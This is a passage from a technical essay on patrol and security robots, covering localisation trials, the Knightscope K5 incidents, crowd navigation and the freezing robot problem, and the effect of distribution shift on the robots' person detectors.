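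The security robot's successful recoveries were mostly near doors and desks. In all three problems in the table, the robot could not get past something because of its local planner, its wheels or the carpet, not because it had lost its position. Sobi covered almost the same distance as the two STRANDS robots with only 240 navigation recoveries, compared with their 1,700. Patrolling a hallway was easier, but Sobi was also a different machine with newer software, so the site may explain only part of the gap.

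Hawes and colleagues also had the software record how long the robot took to travel each link in the network at different times, and how often it failed to get across. The planner then favoured links that had been quick and reliable. This helps the robot avoid a doorway that is busy every lunchtime, but not a barrier that was put up that morning.

### A fusion reactor twice a day

Localisation has caused even less trouble in industrial halls. In *AutoInspect*, Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024) put their navigation software on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, and left the robot at a robotics test facility in Oxfordshire for 49 days. Twice each weekday it walked a round of about 11 minutes, taking photographs and readings at nine points.

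AutoInspect needs a good initial estimate of its position, either from an operator or from a known starting point. It then corrects that estimate twice a second by fitting the latest laser data to a 3D map. This works well while the estimate stays close to the true position, but the system keeps no alternative estimates to fall back on. During the 49 days, operators had to re-enter the robot's position three times.

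The robot needed 13 serious or "fatal" interventions in all. Staniaszek and colleagues use "fatal" to mean a restart of the whole software or the hardware. They put the mean time between interventions at 78 hours, but this includes the time the robot spent standing on its charger. It walked for only 13 hours in the seven weeks, an average of one serious or fatal intervention per hour of walking. Several were caused by a localisation bug that appeared only after the processor had heated up and slowed down, which a more accurate map would not have prevented.

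A second trial, in the hall of the Joint European Torus fusion reactor, went better. In 35 days the robot walked for 19.5 hours and needed six serious or fatal interventions, none of them caused by the core mapping and navigation systems. Although construction and maintenance were going on, photographs the robot took from the same spot weeks apart look nearly identical, so it must have returned to almost the same position each time.

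AutoInspect can also compare laser maps from different rounds and mark objects that have moved. At the test facility it found changes the researchers had made on purpose, as well as some shelving that had moved by accident. The comparison ran offline after the rounds, and the results went to the operators, while the robot continued to navigate by its original map. Such a list would be useful in itself for a security robot, since the guard may want to know that an object has moved.

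### What stands in for walls in a park

Hawes and colleagues say a fixed map worked because fixed features such as walls dominated what the robot's laser measured, although they acknowledge that such a map seems a strange choice for a changing environment. A park has few walls, so the robot would have to rely on tree trunks, lamp posts and nearby buildings. It might also have to go further from its charging station before it could reset its position.

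Tree trunks are good landmarks. Mattamala and colleagues ran 16 missions with a 50 kg four-legged robot called ANYmal in Finnish, Swiss and British forests in 2023 and 2024. A laser and inertial sensors were enough to track its position, because the trees and the ground had plenty of features for the software to match. But the robot made its map as it went, whereas a security robot has to locate itself on a map made weeks or months earlier.

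The researchers tried this too, in the Forest of Dean in England. A person mapped the wood with a laser scanner on a backpack, and the robot then recorded three walks of its own. Software run afterwards matched between 13% and 36% of the robot's scans to the map. Mattamala and colleagues attribute the low rate to their strict checks. Half the gaps between matches were shorter than a metre, but the longest was 28 metres, a long way for a robot to go without matching its position to the map on a path beside a pond. The map and the walks date from the same winter campaign, so the test does not show whether a map of bare trees still works in summer.

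Moving through the forest was harder. ANYmal covered more than 80% of the distance on its own, but a safety operator with a remote control followed it throughout and took over 67 times in 4.1 km, or about once every 60 metres. Most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds and helped the robot when it could not find a path. In the Forest of Dean in February, the robot averaged 66 metres between interventions. In undergrowth about half a metre high near Oxford in June, it averaged between 16 and 34 metres, depending on the mission. None of these missions involved crowds.

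A well-kept park is easier to cross than that, and a robot that stays on paved paths avoids the undergrowth. The trials suggest that a robot with a good laser can keep track of its position among trees, but they don't show that it can patrol a park for a year without a new map.

### Steps, loose bricks and water

A robot that knows exactly where it is may still be unable to cross the ground in front of it. Stuede and colleagues planned for Sobi to drive between buildings on its own, but the door sills were 20 to 30 mm high, too much for a 150 kg robot with 26 cm wheels. The campus was still under construction when they designed the robot, and they had assumed that the doorways would be accessible. Lim told Thomas that some of Ademco's robots were so tall and narrow at the base that they toppled over on uneven ground. The company had to change the route because it could not reasonably ask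 customers to change the terrain.

A drop is harder for a robot to detect than a wall. A laser that scans horizontally at shin height detects a wall, but its readings are the same whether the floor ahead is level or drops down a flight of steps. Designers therefore add sensors that point at the ground, or mark the steps on the map as a no-go zone. A no-go zone protects the robot only if the error in the robot's estimated position is no larger than the margin around the zone.

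Even sensors pointed at the ground measure its shape, not whether it will support a robot. In Finland, ANYmal sank up to its body in a bog and the operators had to end the mission. Mattamala and colleagues write that neither laser nor camera could have revealed the danger in advance.

The best-known accident of this kind happened on Monday 17 July 2017 at Washington Harbour, an office and shopping complex in Washington, DC. Bisnow's *Suicide Robot* gives the property manager's account. Knightscope engineers had walked a K5, nicknamed Steve, around the complex the week before to map its route. That Monday was its first day without them. It set off around 8 a.m., and soon after 2 p.m. it left the route, went down some stairs and ended up in the fountain.

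The manager, MRP Realty, spoke to witnesses and checked the outdoor security cameras, and found that nobody had pushed the robot. MRP's Allison Johnson said they did not know what had happened and mentioned a programming error or the weather as possible causes. Engadget's *Drowned security robot wasn't a victim of foul play* (2017) reasoned that the robot must have decided to leave its route, but a skidding wheel can also turn a robot.

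Later that month, Knightscope attributed the incident to a skid. Its vice president, Stacy Stephens, told Robitzski in *'Suicidal Robot' Investigation Finds There was 'No Foul Play'* that the wheel-slip software had been "unable to detect a certain wheel skid" on loose bricks. He said this had made the cliff identification system, which is meant to recognise drops, unsuitable in that instance.

The explanation is plausible, because a skidding wheel turns without moving the robot as far as the software calculates. But Stephens does not explain in the statement why a skid would stop the robot from recognising the stairs. The robot may have detected the edge and slid over it, or the software may have misjudged how close the edge was. The bricks can't fully explain the accident either, as the robot had already been on duty for about six hours. Perhaps they were loose in only one place.

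Nobody outside Knightscope seems to have checked this. MRP's cameras and witnesses could rule out a push, but they could not show what the wheel-slip software had calculated. Knightscope investigated its own robot, and neither Bisnow nor Robitzski mentions any published sensor data. A replacement K5 patrolled the same complex over the following days, but Robitzski does not say whether Knightscope had changed the software or the route first.

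## Moving among people

A person three metres ahead of a robot will probably be somewhere else by the time the robot gets there, and where they go depends partly on what the robot does. The local planner in the Navigation2 trial treated each person as an occupied patch of floor, without predicting where they would go. That is good enough in a university corridor, where students can easily walk around a slow robot. In busier places, a planner has to predict people's movements, and its predictions can leave the robot with nowhere to drive.

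### Two people in a corridor

Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classes every forward path as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a usable path typically exists. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this the freezing robot problem.

Take an invented example. A robot 0.8 m wide drives at 1 m/s down the middle of a corridor 6 m wide. Seven metres ahead, two people walk towards it side by side at 1.3 m/s, each 1.5 m from the nearest wall, so the robot will meet them in about three seconds. The planner expects them to keep going straight but allows for error. It forbids the robot to enter a circle around each predicted position, with a radius of 0.3 m for the walker's body plus two standard deviations of the prediction error. The standard deviation grows by 0.25 m per second, so after *t* seconds the radius in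 metres is

$$r(t) = 0.3 + 2 \times 0.25\,t$$

| Seconds ahead | Standard deviation | Radius of each circle | Gap between the circles | Gap at each wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0.3 m | 2.4 m | 1.2 m |
| 1 | 0.25 m | 0.8 m | 1.4 m | 0.7 m |
| 2 | 0.5 m | 1.3 m | 0.4 m | 0.2 m |
| 3 | 0.75 m | 1.8 m | none | none |

After three seconds each walker's circle is 3.6 m across, and two side by side are wider than the 6 m corridor. The planner finds no safe way past, although the walkers' bodies take up only 1.2 m of that width.

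With only two walkers, the robot loses a few seconds at most. As they come closer, the planner predicts less far ahead, so the circles shrink and the gap reopens. In a steady stream of people, another pair is always three seconds away, so the gap stays closed.

One remedy is to stop the circles from growing. Some planners hold the standard deviation at the level of the measurement error, because the robot will soon measure everyone's position again. If the standard deviation stays at 0.25 m in the example, the gap never falls below 1.4 m and the robot drives through it.

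### Why perfect prediction is not enough

Trautman and one of his supervisors, Andreas Krause, described the freezing robot problem in 2010. They claimed that in a dense enough crowd, a robot would freeze even if it knew exactly where each person was going to walk.

Suppose the planner makes no errors, so each circle has a radius of just 0.3 m. Five people walk abreast down the corridor, 1.2 m apart. The gaps between their circles are 0.6 m wide, too narrow for the robot. A person as wide as the robot coming the other way would still get through, because two of the walkers would each move over by about 15 cm and open a gap of 0.9 m. People in crowds constantly make room for one another like this, and a planner that predicts each person separately leaves it out.

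Trautman derives the problem from the expected cost of a path:

$$J(f^R) = \int c(f^R, f)\; p(f \mid z)\; df$$

Here *f^R* is the robot's path, *f* stands for everyone else's paths and *z* for what the sensors have measured so far. The cost *c* is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. The formula averages this cost over all the ways people might move.

If a robot could predict everyone's movements perfectly, its only remaining difficulty would be finding a route around their paths. Each extra person adds a path, which can make the best available route worse but never better. In a fixed area, enough people will block every route. Uncertain predictions make the problem harder because the robot must leave more space around each path.

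The flaw is in the term *p(f | z)*, which does not contain the robot's path, so the planner assumes that people will walk the same way whatever the robot does. Trautman accepts that this matters only above a certain density. With two walkers in the corridor, better prediction would solve the problem.

### A model in which people make room

One could instead assume that everyone gives way to whatever the robot does. Trautman rejects this because the planner would treat the crowd as fully under its control, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. His own model treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts all the paths together:

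$$p(f^R, f \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\psi(f^R, f)\;\prod_i p(f^i \mid z^i)$$

The product on the right contains a separate prediction for each person and for the robot, and *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The interaction term *ψ* ties the predictions together. It multiplies one factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

$$1 - \alpha \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

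where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the width of the safety margin and *α* its strength. With *α* at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two are in the same spot, 0.40 if they are one *h* apart and 0.99 at three times *h*. Paths that bring people too close together therefore become very improbable, and distant pairs have almost no effect on each other.

In the row of five, the planner gives a tiny probability to a set of paths in which the robot drives into people who do not move aside. A set in which two walkers each shift by 15 cm gets a much higher probability, since a shift of that size is normal for someone walking. The planner draws many such sets, picks the most probable and moves the robot one step along its path in that set. Then it measures again and repeats. If a walker keeps coming straight at the robot, the new measurements gradually outweigh the assumption that he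 will move aside, and the robot goes around him.

### Lunchtime in a cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a robot in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. Over about three months, it attempted roughly 800 runs of 6 m through the lunchtime crowd between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, and completed 488. At first, people hardly noticed the robot once the crowd exceeded 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers then gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat, and people responded well.

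They compared five ways of controlling the robot:

| Method | Completed runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative planner, which predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Joint model with one goal per person | 89 | 28% |
| Joint model with several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |
| Reactive planner, which slows or stops for people ahead | 80 (by subtraction) | None, by design |
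| Human with a remote control | 85 | None, by definition |

A run counted as unsafe, even without a collision, if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. An operator then pressed the emergency stop. By this measure, the non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the better joint planner. It expected nobody to make room, but it rarely froze in place. It tried to creep along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough.

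The threefold difference overstates the benefit of the joint model, because the joint planner happened to run more often when the cafeteria was emptier. The paper gives the number of unsafe runs at each crowd level, which makes it possible to correct for this. If the better joint planner had faced the same mix of crowds as the non-cooperative one, its share of unsafe runs would have been about 32% instead of 19%, still about half the non-cooperative planner's rate.

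The reactive planner could not make progress through crowds averaging more than 0.55 people per square metre, which is 11 people in the 20-square-metre test area. When the area was fuller, the robot waited until people left. But this planner could only drive straight ahead, at up to 0.3 m/s, less than a quarter of walking pace. Trautman and colleagues wanted to see how well the simplest design would work. A reactive planner that could steer might cope with a somewhat denser crowd.

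According to the paper's abstract, the joint planner performed on a par with human operators at close to one person per square metre. This can refer only to how long the robot took to cross. Above 0.8 people per square metre, when people stand nearly shoulder to shoulder, every autonomous planner that could steer failed consistently, and the human operators also found the robot extremely hard to drive.

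Two features of the experiment made the robot's task easier than a patrol. Three stereo cameras on the ceiling tracked the crowd, while a patrolling robot has to detect people from its own height, where people in front block its view of those behind. The software gave the planner data on only the five most relevant people, and Trautman and colleagues argue that a good tracker on the robot would provide much the same information. The emergency-stop operator also stayed within a few metres of the robot, which they admit probably influenced the crowd. The paper does not explain what happened in the 300 or so attempts that produced no completed run.

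### Simulated people give way too easily

Since then, most software for steering robots through crowds has learned in simulation, usually by reinforcement learning. The software tries out movements, earning a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for collisions. If the simulated people give way too readily, it learns to drive aggressively and still gets a perfect score.

In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) tested planners on a recording of real pedestrians. They removed one pedestrian from the recording and gave the planner that person's start and destination, so at least one way through the crowd existed. The closest any two people in the data came to each other was 21 cm. One learned planner, which had caused no collisions in its developers' simulation, came closer than that to someone in 17% of 181 short runs. The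 dynamic window approach, a standard method that tries out possible speeds and turns for the next moment, did so in 24% of runs, and a new version of the joint model did so in 5%.

Trautman and Patel also retrained the learned planner in crowds of different densities. After training in a dense corridor, it took long detours, and after training in a sparse one, it passed too close to people. They could not find a training crowd that produced better results than the original one.

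People in a recording cannot react to the robot, so this test underrates a robot that real pedestrians would have cooperated with. It does show what happens when nobody makes room, as happens when people are looking at their phones. Trautman and Patel stress that they did no real-world tests, and they suggest using recordings to rule planners out rather than to approve them.

A robot can also avoid some freezing without help from the crowd. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts which pedestrians are about to close in on the robot, draws a zone around their future positions and steers the robot through the smallest turn that avoids it. Where possible, the robot passes behind people so as not to slow them down. In simulation and on two real robots indoors, the method reduced freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods in difficult scenarios. Sathyamoorthy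 and colleagues write that beyond a certain crowd density, freezing is hard to avoid completely unless people cooperate.

Another approach is to ask people to move. The robot in *L2B* (2020) can address pedestrians to clear a path. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes an earlier system that could also draw in its arm or touch someone lightly. A security robot already has a loudspeaker, so asking needs little extra equipment, but a robot that has to ask every few metres will soon annoy people.

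### When the crowd hides the walls

Crowds also interfere with localisation, because the laser has to reach the walls before the software can match its readings to the map. If people are 0.4 m wide and stand at random, the chance that a beam travels *R* metres without hitting anyone is roughly

$$e^{-0.4\,\rho R}$$

where *ρ* is the number of people per square metre. Suppose the walls are 10 m away and a scan contains 180 readings. With one person per 10 square metres, about 120 readings reach the walls. At 0.55 people per square metre, only about 20 do. The software can discard readings that are much shorter than the map predicts, but it then has little left to match. MINERVA, a robot that guided visitors around a Washington museum in 1998, used a camera pointed at the ceiling, which a crowd cannot hide.

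Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, compared three navigation systems on a simulated robot in three crowded places. They counted the robot as frozen if it moved forward at less than 0.2 m/s for ten seconds, and as lost if its position estimate was more than 3 m off for ten seconds. The standard system combined the dynamic window approach with laser localisation. The second replaced the dynamic window approach with a learned local planner. The third could also drive the robot to a place with many corners when its position became uncertain.

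| Simulated place | Outcome | Standard system | Learned planner | Learned planner with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Lost | 32% | 63% | 36% |
| | Frozen | 65% | 17% | 3% |
| | Arrived | 3% | 20% | 61% |
| Supermarket | Lost | 18% | 86% | 20% |
| | Frozen | 82% | 10% | 12% |
| | Arrived | 0% | 4% | 68% |
| Airport | Lost | 16% | 71% | 10% |
| | Frozen | 84% | 5% | 28% |
| | Arrived | 0% | 24% | 62% |

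The learned planner almost eliminated freezing in the simulated airport, but the robot then got lost in 71% of runs. It had rarely got lost before, mainly because it had rarely travelled far enough to do so. An operator who replaces only the planner may therefore find that the robot fails in a different way and makes little more progress.

The percentages probably exaggerate the danger for a well-equipped robot, because the simulated laser reached only 6 m and in a large hall would often have missed the walls even without a crowd. Fan and colleagues also ran the third system on a real robot in a canteen at mealtime. They report that it kept moving and found its position, but give no success rate.

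### Language models and etiquette

A robot can avoid every obstacle and still be rude, for example by passing between two people who are talking. Most of the planners described so far work with positions and speeds, so they can't distinguish a conversation from two people who happen to stand close together. Since 2025, several groups have used vision-language models, which are foundation models that take in images and text, to judge such situations.

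These models are slow. Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, put their delay at between a few hundred milliseconds and several seconds, whereas a local planner has to update the robot's movement about ten times a second. In the corridor example, the robot and the walkers get 4.6 m closer in two seconds, so the output of a model with that delay would be out of date.

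Most designs therefore don't let the model steer the robot directly. In *G2-Nav* (2026), the model marks areas and people on a map of how strongly the robot should avoid each spot. An ordinary planner then uses this map, and a fast safety check covers periods when the model's answer is out of date. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) first computes several paths that avoid obstacles, then has a model choose the most polite. To save time, it uses a smaller model trained to imitate the judgment of larger ones. *Narrate2Nav* (2025) uses language only during training, so the finished system turns camera images directly into movement.

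All three include tests on real robots. The system in *From Obstacles to Etiquette* behaved more politely and reached its goals more efficiently than earlier methods. *Narrate2Nav* improved on the next best method by more than 40%, both on a real robot and on recorded data, but this relative gain does not show how often the robot still failed. The tests in *From Obstacles to Etiquette* used a Spot robot in arranged social situations under controlled conditions. A station at rush hour is harder, and Cai and colleagues point out that the field lacks a standard way to measure how well such systems would perform in use.

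An earlier, longer trial took place at Amsterdam's busy Schiphol airport in 2015 and 2016, where the European project SPENCER tested a robot built to lead transfer passengers to their gates. *SPENCER* (Triebel, Arras and colleagues, 2016) describes how the software tracked the people around the robot and identified who was walking together, so that the robot would not cut through a family. The trial is more relevant to stations than a simulation would be, because it involved real crowds with luggage and little time. But a guide robot can slow down when the hall fills up, as long as its passengers catch their flight, while a security robot on its way to an alarm has less time to spare.

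### The price of stopping

Whatever its planner does, a robot among the public also needs a simpler safeguard. The robot dog at LaGuardia freezes if anyone enters its safety radius. Its operator, the facilities company ABM, expects children to try to play with it, according to AviationPros, and has put a "don't touch" sign on it. The robot can stop without predicting where a child will go next, but its sensor must detect the child in time.

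The radius needed depends mainly on speed. Suppose a robot moving at a walking pace of 1.3 m/s takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1.5 m/s². It travels about 0.8 m in the 1.1 seconds it takes to stop. A toddler running towards it at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.6 m in that time, so the robot must start reacting when the child is 2.4 m away. In a crowd of 0.55 people per square metre, about five people would be within that distance in the half-circle ahead, and the robot would hardly ever move.

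At 0.3 m/s the same robot can stop within 0.1 m, and it needs a clear half-circle ahead with a radius of only 0.7 m. That area would contain fewer than 0.5 people on average, so the robot could edge forward, but it would need more than five minutes to cross a 100 m concourse. An operator can choose a fast robot that keeps stopping or a slow one that arrives late, and neither is much use for answering an alarm.

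A stationary robot can also confuse people. Trautman and colleagues observed that people could not easily tell whether a stopped robot was switched off or waiting for them. When their joint planner found no way forward, it turned the robot on the spot. People understood this better because they could see that the robot was trying to go somewhere, and they could step out of its way.

### The toddler in Palo Alto

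In July 2016, a K5 and a 16-month-old boy collided at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. His mother, Tiffany Teng, told the local TV station ABC7 that the robot hit her son's head, he fell face down, and the robot kept going and ran over his right foot. The boy had a swollen foot and a scraped leg, but no broken bones.

Knightscope gave a different account, saying that the boy had left his guardians and run towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. It said he then ran backwards into the front of the robot, which stopped, and he fell. According to the company, the robot's sensors registered no vibration alert and its motors showed no fault like those an obstacle would cause. Knightscope apologised and called it a freakish accident.

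Knightscope and Teng agree that the robot touched a small child, but disagree on who ran into whom and whether the robot stopped. The lack of a motor fault is weak evidence, since a toddler's foot offers a heavy machine much less resistance than a wall does. Knightscope had the sensor data but also an interest in the result, while Teng was there but had only a few frightening seconds to observe.

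If Teng is right, the safety stop failed, either because the sensors missed a child less than a metre tall or because the robot did not brake in time. If Knightscope is right, the robot detected the boy and steered around where it expected him to go, but he went somewhere else. In that case, stopping earlier would probably have been better than veering. A child can still run into a stationary robot, but it can't roll over his foot.

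### People who block robots on purpose

People can deliberately block a robot that stops for anyone in its way. In the cafeteria, one visitor noticed the robot turning in place to find a way out and moved with it so that he always stood in front. Trautman and colleagues call this the "robot dance". The joint model assumes that people want to avoid a collision and continue on their way, so it gives the robot no good way to respond to someone who is trying to block it.

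*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot in a Japanese shopping centre whose path children repeatedly blocked. Some insulted the robot, and a few kicked or punched it. *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* (Nomura, Kanda and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with 23 children aged five to nine who had mistreated a robot. Most said they were curious about how the robot would react or enjoyed mistreating it. About half believed the robot could perceive what they were doing, so making a robot seem more alive may not protect it.

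Brščić and colleagues programmed their robot to move away before it was abused. The software estimated the risk of abuse from the positions of the people nearby, and if the risk was high, the robot moved towards taller people, who were probably parents. This reduced the abuse in the shopping centre. A security robot could do the same, but it would then abandon part of its patrol whenever a group of children appeared.

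An escort like the one in Times Square would deter such people, but few clients can spare the staff. A thief can also exploit the safety stop by having a friend stand in front of the robot while he steals something round the corner. The blocked robot can still film the friend and alert the control room, so it is no worse than a fixed camera at that spot, but it cannot go and see what the thief is doing.

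## Distribution shift: when the world differs from the training data

A robot blocked by a thief's friend can still film the thief, but the footage only helps if the robot's detector recognises what it shows. On patrol, the camera can capture images quite unlike those the detector was trained on. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the statistics of a model's training data and those of the data it processes in use.

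More formally, let *x* be an image and *y* its correct label. Training images come from one probability distribution over *x* and *y*, and patrol images come from another. Shift means that the two differ. Either distribution splits in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

The world can differ from the training data in how common each kind of image is, *P(x)*, how common each label is, *P(y)*, or which label an image should get, *P(y | x)*.

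### Wet coats, rare smoke and a new rule

Suppose engineers train a person detector on pictures of a lit lobby, and the client sends the robot into a car park on a rainy night. The pictures look different, but someone in a wet coat is still a person. This is covariate shift, which *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) defines as a change in *P(x)* while *P(y | x)* stays the same. Training on pictures of rainy nights would help.

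Label shift is a change in *P(y)*, the frequency of each label. Engineers often train a smoke detector on pictures half of which contain smoke, because the detector learns little from thousands of pictures without it. In the car park, perhaps one picture in a million contains smoke. The smoke looks the same, but a network trained on the half-and-half mix will raise the alarm too readily when a picture is ambiguous.

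In concept shift, *P(y | x)* changes, so the same picture needs a new label. If a museum starts accepting evening deliveries, a man standing in its loading bay at 9 p.m. should no longer be labelled an intruder. Someone must add the new rule to the software, because more pictures of the bay would not supply it. The *SafeGuard ASF* prototype keeps its allowed hours in a separate rule, so operators can change them without retraining the detector.

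Sensor noise is random error in a measurement, such as the grain in a dim photograph. A detector can cope with it if the training pictures were equally grainy, but noise that is stronger on patrol than it was in training is also a covariate shift.

Overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images, produces a different pattern of scores. These numbers are invented:

| | Training images | Held-out images from the same site | Images from a new site |
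|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted detector | 99% | 75% | 74% |
| Detector facing a shift | 96% | 95% | 70% |

Engineers notice overfitting before they ship the detector, because the held-out score is poor. They cannot notice the shift until they test somewhere else.

### One detector, two scores

A test that includes the difficult conditions can still mislead a client if it mixes them in the wrong proportions. If a detector finds 95% of people in a lit lobby and 60% in night rain, its overall detection rate depends on how much of the test comes from each setting.

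| | People found | Share of the test set | Share of the patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit lobby | 95% | 95% | 30% |
| Night rain | 60% | 5% | 70% |
| Overall | | 93% | 70.5% |

The overall detection rates are weighted averages. For the test set, 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% gives about 93%. For the patrol, 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% gives 70.5%. The same software therefore misses about 7 people in 100 in the test and almost 30 in 100 on patrol.

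A client who knew both separate figures could have calculated the 70.5% before signing, using the site's opening hours and a weather record, but the 93% alone is not enough. If the test set had contained no night rain, the score would have been 95%, and nobody could have calculated the 70.5% because there would have been no figure for night rain.

### A limit on how bad it can get

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the error in new conditions. It applies to a classifier *h* that answers yes or no, for example whether a patch of an image shows a person:

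$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The left side is the error in the target conditions *T*, here the rainy car park. The first term on the right is the error in the source conditions *S*, here the lobby. Engineers can measure this error on held-out images.

The middle term is the distance between the two sets of conditions. Two versions of the network with different adjustable numbers can classify the same picture differently, and their rate of disagreement may differ between lobby pictures and car park pictures. The distance is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of versions.

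The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, adding the errors in the two places, that a single classifier of this type can achieve. If λ is large, no such classifier works well in both places.

The bound follows from three inequalities. In the car park, *h*'s error rate is at most the joint classifier's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most their disagreement rate in the lobby plus half the distance. Their disagreement rate in the lobby is at most the sum of their error rates there. If *h* errs on 4% of lobby pictures, half the distance is 30%, and the joint classifier errs on 3% of lobby pictures and 7% of car park pictures, then *h* errs on at most 44% of car park pictures.

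The bound is only an upper limit, so the true error rate could be far below 44%, and often the limit is too high to be informative. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a distance of this kind by training a classifier to tell unlabelled pictures of the two places apart. If the classifier succeeds easily, the distance is large, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the bound is then loose. For example, brightness alone separates a lit lobby from a rainy night, so half the distance would be close to 100%, and the bound would rule out almost no error rate.

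The terms are also hard to measure. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that measuring the distance requires a search for the worst case. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), estimating λ usually requires some labelled data from the target. A client who had plenty of that data could test the detector on it instead. The bound also concerns the average error over all pictures, so it doesn't show which ones the detector will get wrong.

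A better learning method cannot replace inspecting the site. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes two target situations that produce identical training data but require different answers, so no method that learns only from that data can guarantee a low error in both. The museum's loading bay is an example, because the old pictures are the same whether or not the museum will accept evening deliveries next month.

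### Learning the lamp instead of the intruder

A detector can fail in new surroundings even when the person in the picture looks the same. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers for the wrong reason, both on the training data and on test data from the same source.

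Suppose an engineer trains a neural network to detect intruders, using photographs of staff posing as intruders in a corridor one evening and of the same corridor empty the next morning. The lamps are on in all the intruder pictures and off in all the others. A glowing lamp in a fixed place is much easier to learn to recognize than a human body in hundreds of poses, so the network soon relies on the lamp. Its error on these pictures is then close to zero, so further training does little to teach it what a person looks like.

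Suppose a security robot's intruder detector is trained on pictures from two sessions, one with intruders in the evening, when the lamps were on, and one without intruders during the day, when the lamps were off. The detector may learn to recognize lit lamps instead of intruders. It still scores 99% on held-out pictures from the same two sessions, because the lamps are on in every picture with an intruder. On patrol, it raises an alarm every evening when the lamps come on and ignores an intruder at noon.

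*One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites earlier work in which networks gave the same object different labels in different surroundings, and warns that shortcuts are hard to prevent when the collected images share similar backgrounds. A robot that films the same few corridors every night produces such images. A change of background can also affect robots that handle objects. In *DexRoam* (2026), a new background cut one robot's success at picking up a can from 50% to 20%.

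Geirhos and colleagues connect shortcuts to findings from psychology and education, and suggest that they may be common to all learning systems. For example, a new guard who has only caught teenagers may overlook a well-dressed thief. His supervisor can ask him what he was looking for, which is harder to find out from a robot.

### From blurred photographs to other people's streets

Researchers began measuring shift systematically with photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. ImageNet-C, from 2019, adds blur, noise, artificial weather and other damage to ImageNet test pictures at five strengths. The same year, Recht and colleagues collected new ImageNet test pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and existing models still scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on them. WILDS, a later collection, covers real changes of time, place and data source.

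These early benchmarks mostly test whether a model can name what is in a picture. A patrol robot's detector also has to find a person in the scene, who may be small, half hidden and far away.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors, trained on 12,424 pictures taken from cars on clear days, in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table shows how well YOLO11m, the best of the five on clear days, detected people. Average precision combines precision and recall over all alarm thresholds. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the marked box enough.

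| Condition | People in the test | Precision | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 4,242 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Snow | 778 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Fog | 238 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 1,826 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Night | 829 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

At night, the detector found 36 people in 100 instead of 55, but the share of its detections that were right hardly changed. Because it missed more people without raising more false alarms, an operator would think the night was quiet. If one of Salem's robots missed someone, the employee who waited for its detections probably missed that person too.

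At night, the other four detectors lost between 35% and 49% of their average precision for people. The bad-weather pictures come from a different collection with its own streets and cameras, so the design doesn't isolate the effect of the weather, although Mahin and colleagues say it does. The change of collection probably matters less than the darkness, since YOLO11m's average over people, cars, buses and trucks was as high in fog as on clear days. The fog result also shows how little the Ben-David bound predicts, because the detector's average score did not fall even though a classifier could easily tell foggy pictures from clear ones.

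The low recall on clear days is partly due to distant pedestrians, whom a robot at walking pace can approach. The K5 also has a thermal camera, which does not need visible light. The size of the loss may therefore differ for a security robot, but some loss is likely if the robot relies on ordinary cameras at night.

Night is predictable, but a new site can differ from the old one in many ways at once. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) lists differences in city, viewpoint, crowd density and how much of each person is hidden as reasons why pedestrian detectors lose accuracy on other datasets. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured this loss by training the same detector on each of four datasets in turn and testing it on all four. Two of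 the datasets, COCO and Objects365, contain many kinds of everyday scenes, while Cityscapes and BDD100K contain only street scenes for driving research.

| Tested on | Trained on COCO | Trained on Objects365 | Trained on BDD100K | Trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.376 | 0.286 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| Objects365 | 0.046 | 0.198 | 0.102 | 0.020 |
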